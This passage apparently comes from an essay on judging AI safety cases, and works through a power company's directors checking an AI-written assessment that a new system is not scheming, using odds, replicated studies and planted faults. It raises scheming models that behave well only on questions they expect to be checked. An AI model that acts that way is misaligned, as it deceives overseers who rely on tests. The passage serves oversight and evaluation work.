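Bowkis and colleagues argue that we can't find out whether skill at checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones without checking the uncheckable ones. If a developer trains a model to predict the results of honesty tests, and those tests don't measure honesty, the training will have the same flaw. A scheming model could also behave well on every question it expects people to check.

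If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be good evidence that its next proof is correct, though a proof checker will verify that proof anyway. It would be much weaker evidence that the AI is right when it says a new AI system is safe.

### A worked decision about a safety argument

Suppose a power company wants a new AI system to run part of its network without staff approving each action. The developer's AI agents have written a safety assessment based on 40 studies, in which they estimate the chance that the system is scheming at below 1 in 1,000. The company's directors cannot judge the studies.

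They begin with the costs. The system would save $10 million, and a scheming one could cause $1 billion of damage. The ratio A / R is 100, so they should accept only if the odds that the system is safe are better than 100 to 1. From the developer's past systems, they guess that the odds before any evidence are 9 to 1. They then plan their checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Ask how many versions of the assessment the agents wrote, which studies they left out, and who chose. If the developer refuses to answer, stop and reject.
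2. Ask an outside specialist which assumptions the studies share.
3. Have an outside team pick eight of the 40 studies at random and repeat them from the original code and data. If ten of the 40 are wrong, this has a 92% chance of including at least one of them.
4. Test the AI assessors on systems whose faults only the examiners know.

They also agree on a stopping rule. They will reject the system if it fails a check and the developer's explanation then fails a new test. They will accept it once the odds pass the required level. If no feasible check could change the decision, they will stop checking and consider a lower-stakes use.

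The developer answers the first question fully. The specialist reports that all 40 studies assume the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and puts the chance that this is wrong at 10%. As with the ten papers that shared a theory, this limits the studies' combined likelihood ratio to about 10. The odds can therefore reach at most 90 to 1, short of 100 to 1. The directors can rule out unsupervised use without paying for the last two checks, because neither would test the shared assumption.

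The directors consider a smaller role for the system. It would control only equipment that staff can switch off by hand, and separate hardware would block any action beyond fixed limits. The directors' own engineers estimate that these restrictions would cap the damage at $50 million, while the savings would fall to $4 million. A / R, the ratio of damage to savings, is now 12.5. The starting odds of 9 to 1 are still too low, but modest evidence would be enough to make up the difference, so the remaining checks are worth paying for.

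The outside team repeats the eight studies and gets the same results, which makes careless or invented work less likely. The directors still leave the odds at 9 to 1, because real experiments can support a wrong conclusion, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents showed.

For the last check, the examiners build 40 small AI systems and plant a hidden fault in 20 of them. The developer's assessors, who do not know which are which, clear 18 of the 20 sound systems and 2 of the 20 faulty ones. That suggests a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. But with only 20 faulty systems, the true rate of missed faults could plausibly be as high as 32%, and real faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. The directors therefore use 32%, which gives a ratio of 2.8 and odds of about 25 to 1, and they approve the smaller role.

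If the assessors had cleared ten of the faulty systems, the same cautious method would have given odds of about 11 to 1, and the directors should have refused. They should also not let the developer keep resubmitting a rejected system. A faulty system would probably pass eventually, like a flawed paper sent to one journal after another. In five independent attempts, it would have an 85% chance of passing at least once.

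The approval covers only the version the assessors examined. If the developer replaces it with a more capable one, the directors need a new assessment with new planted faults, because the assessors may have learned from the old ones.
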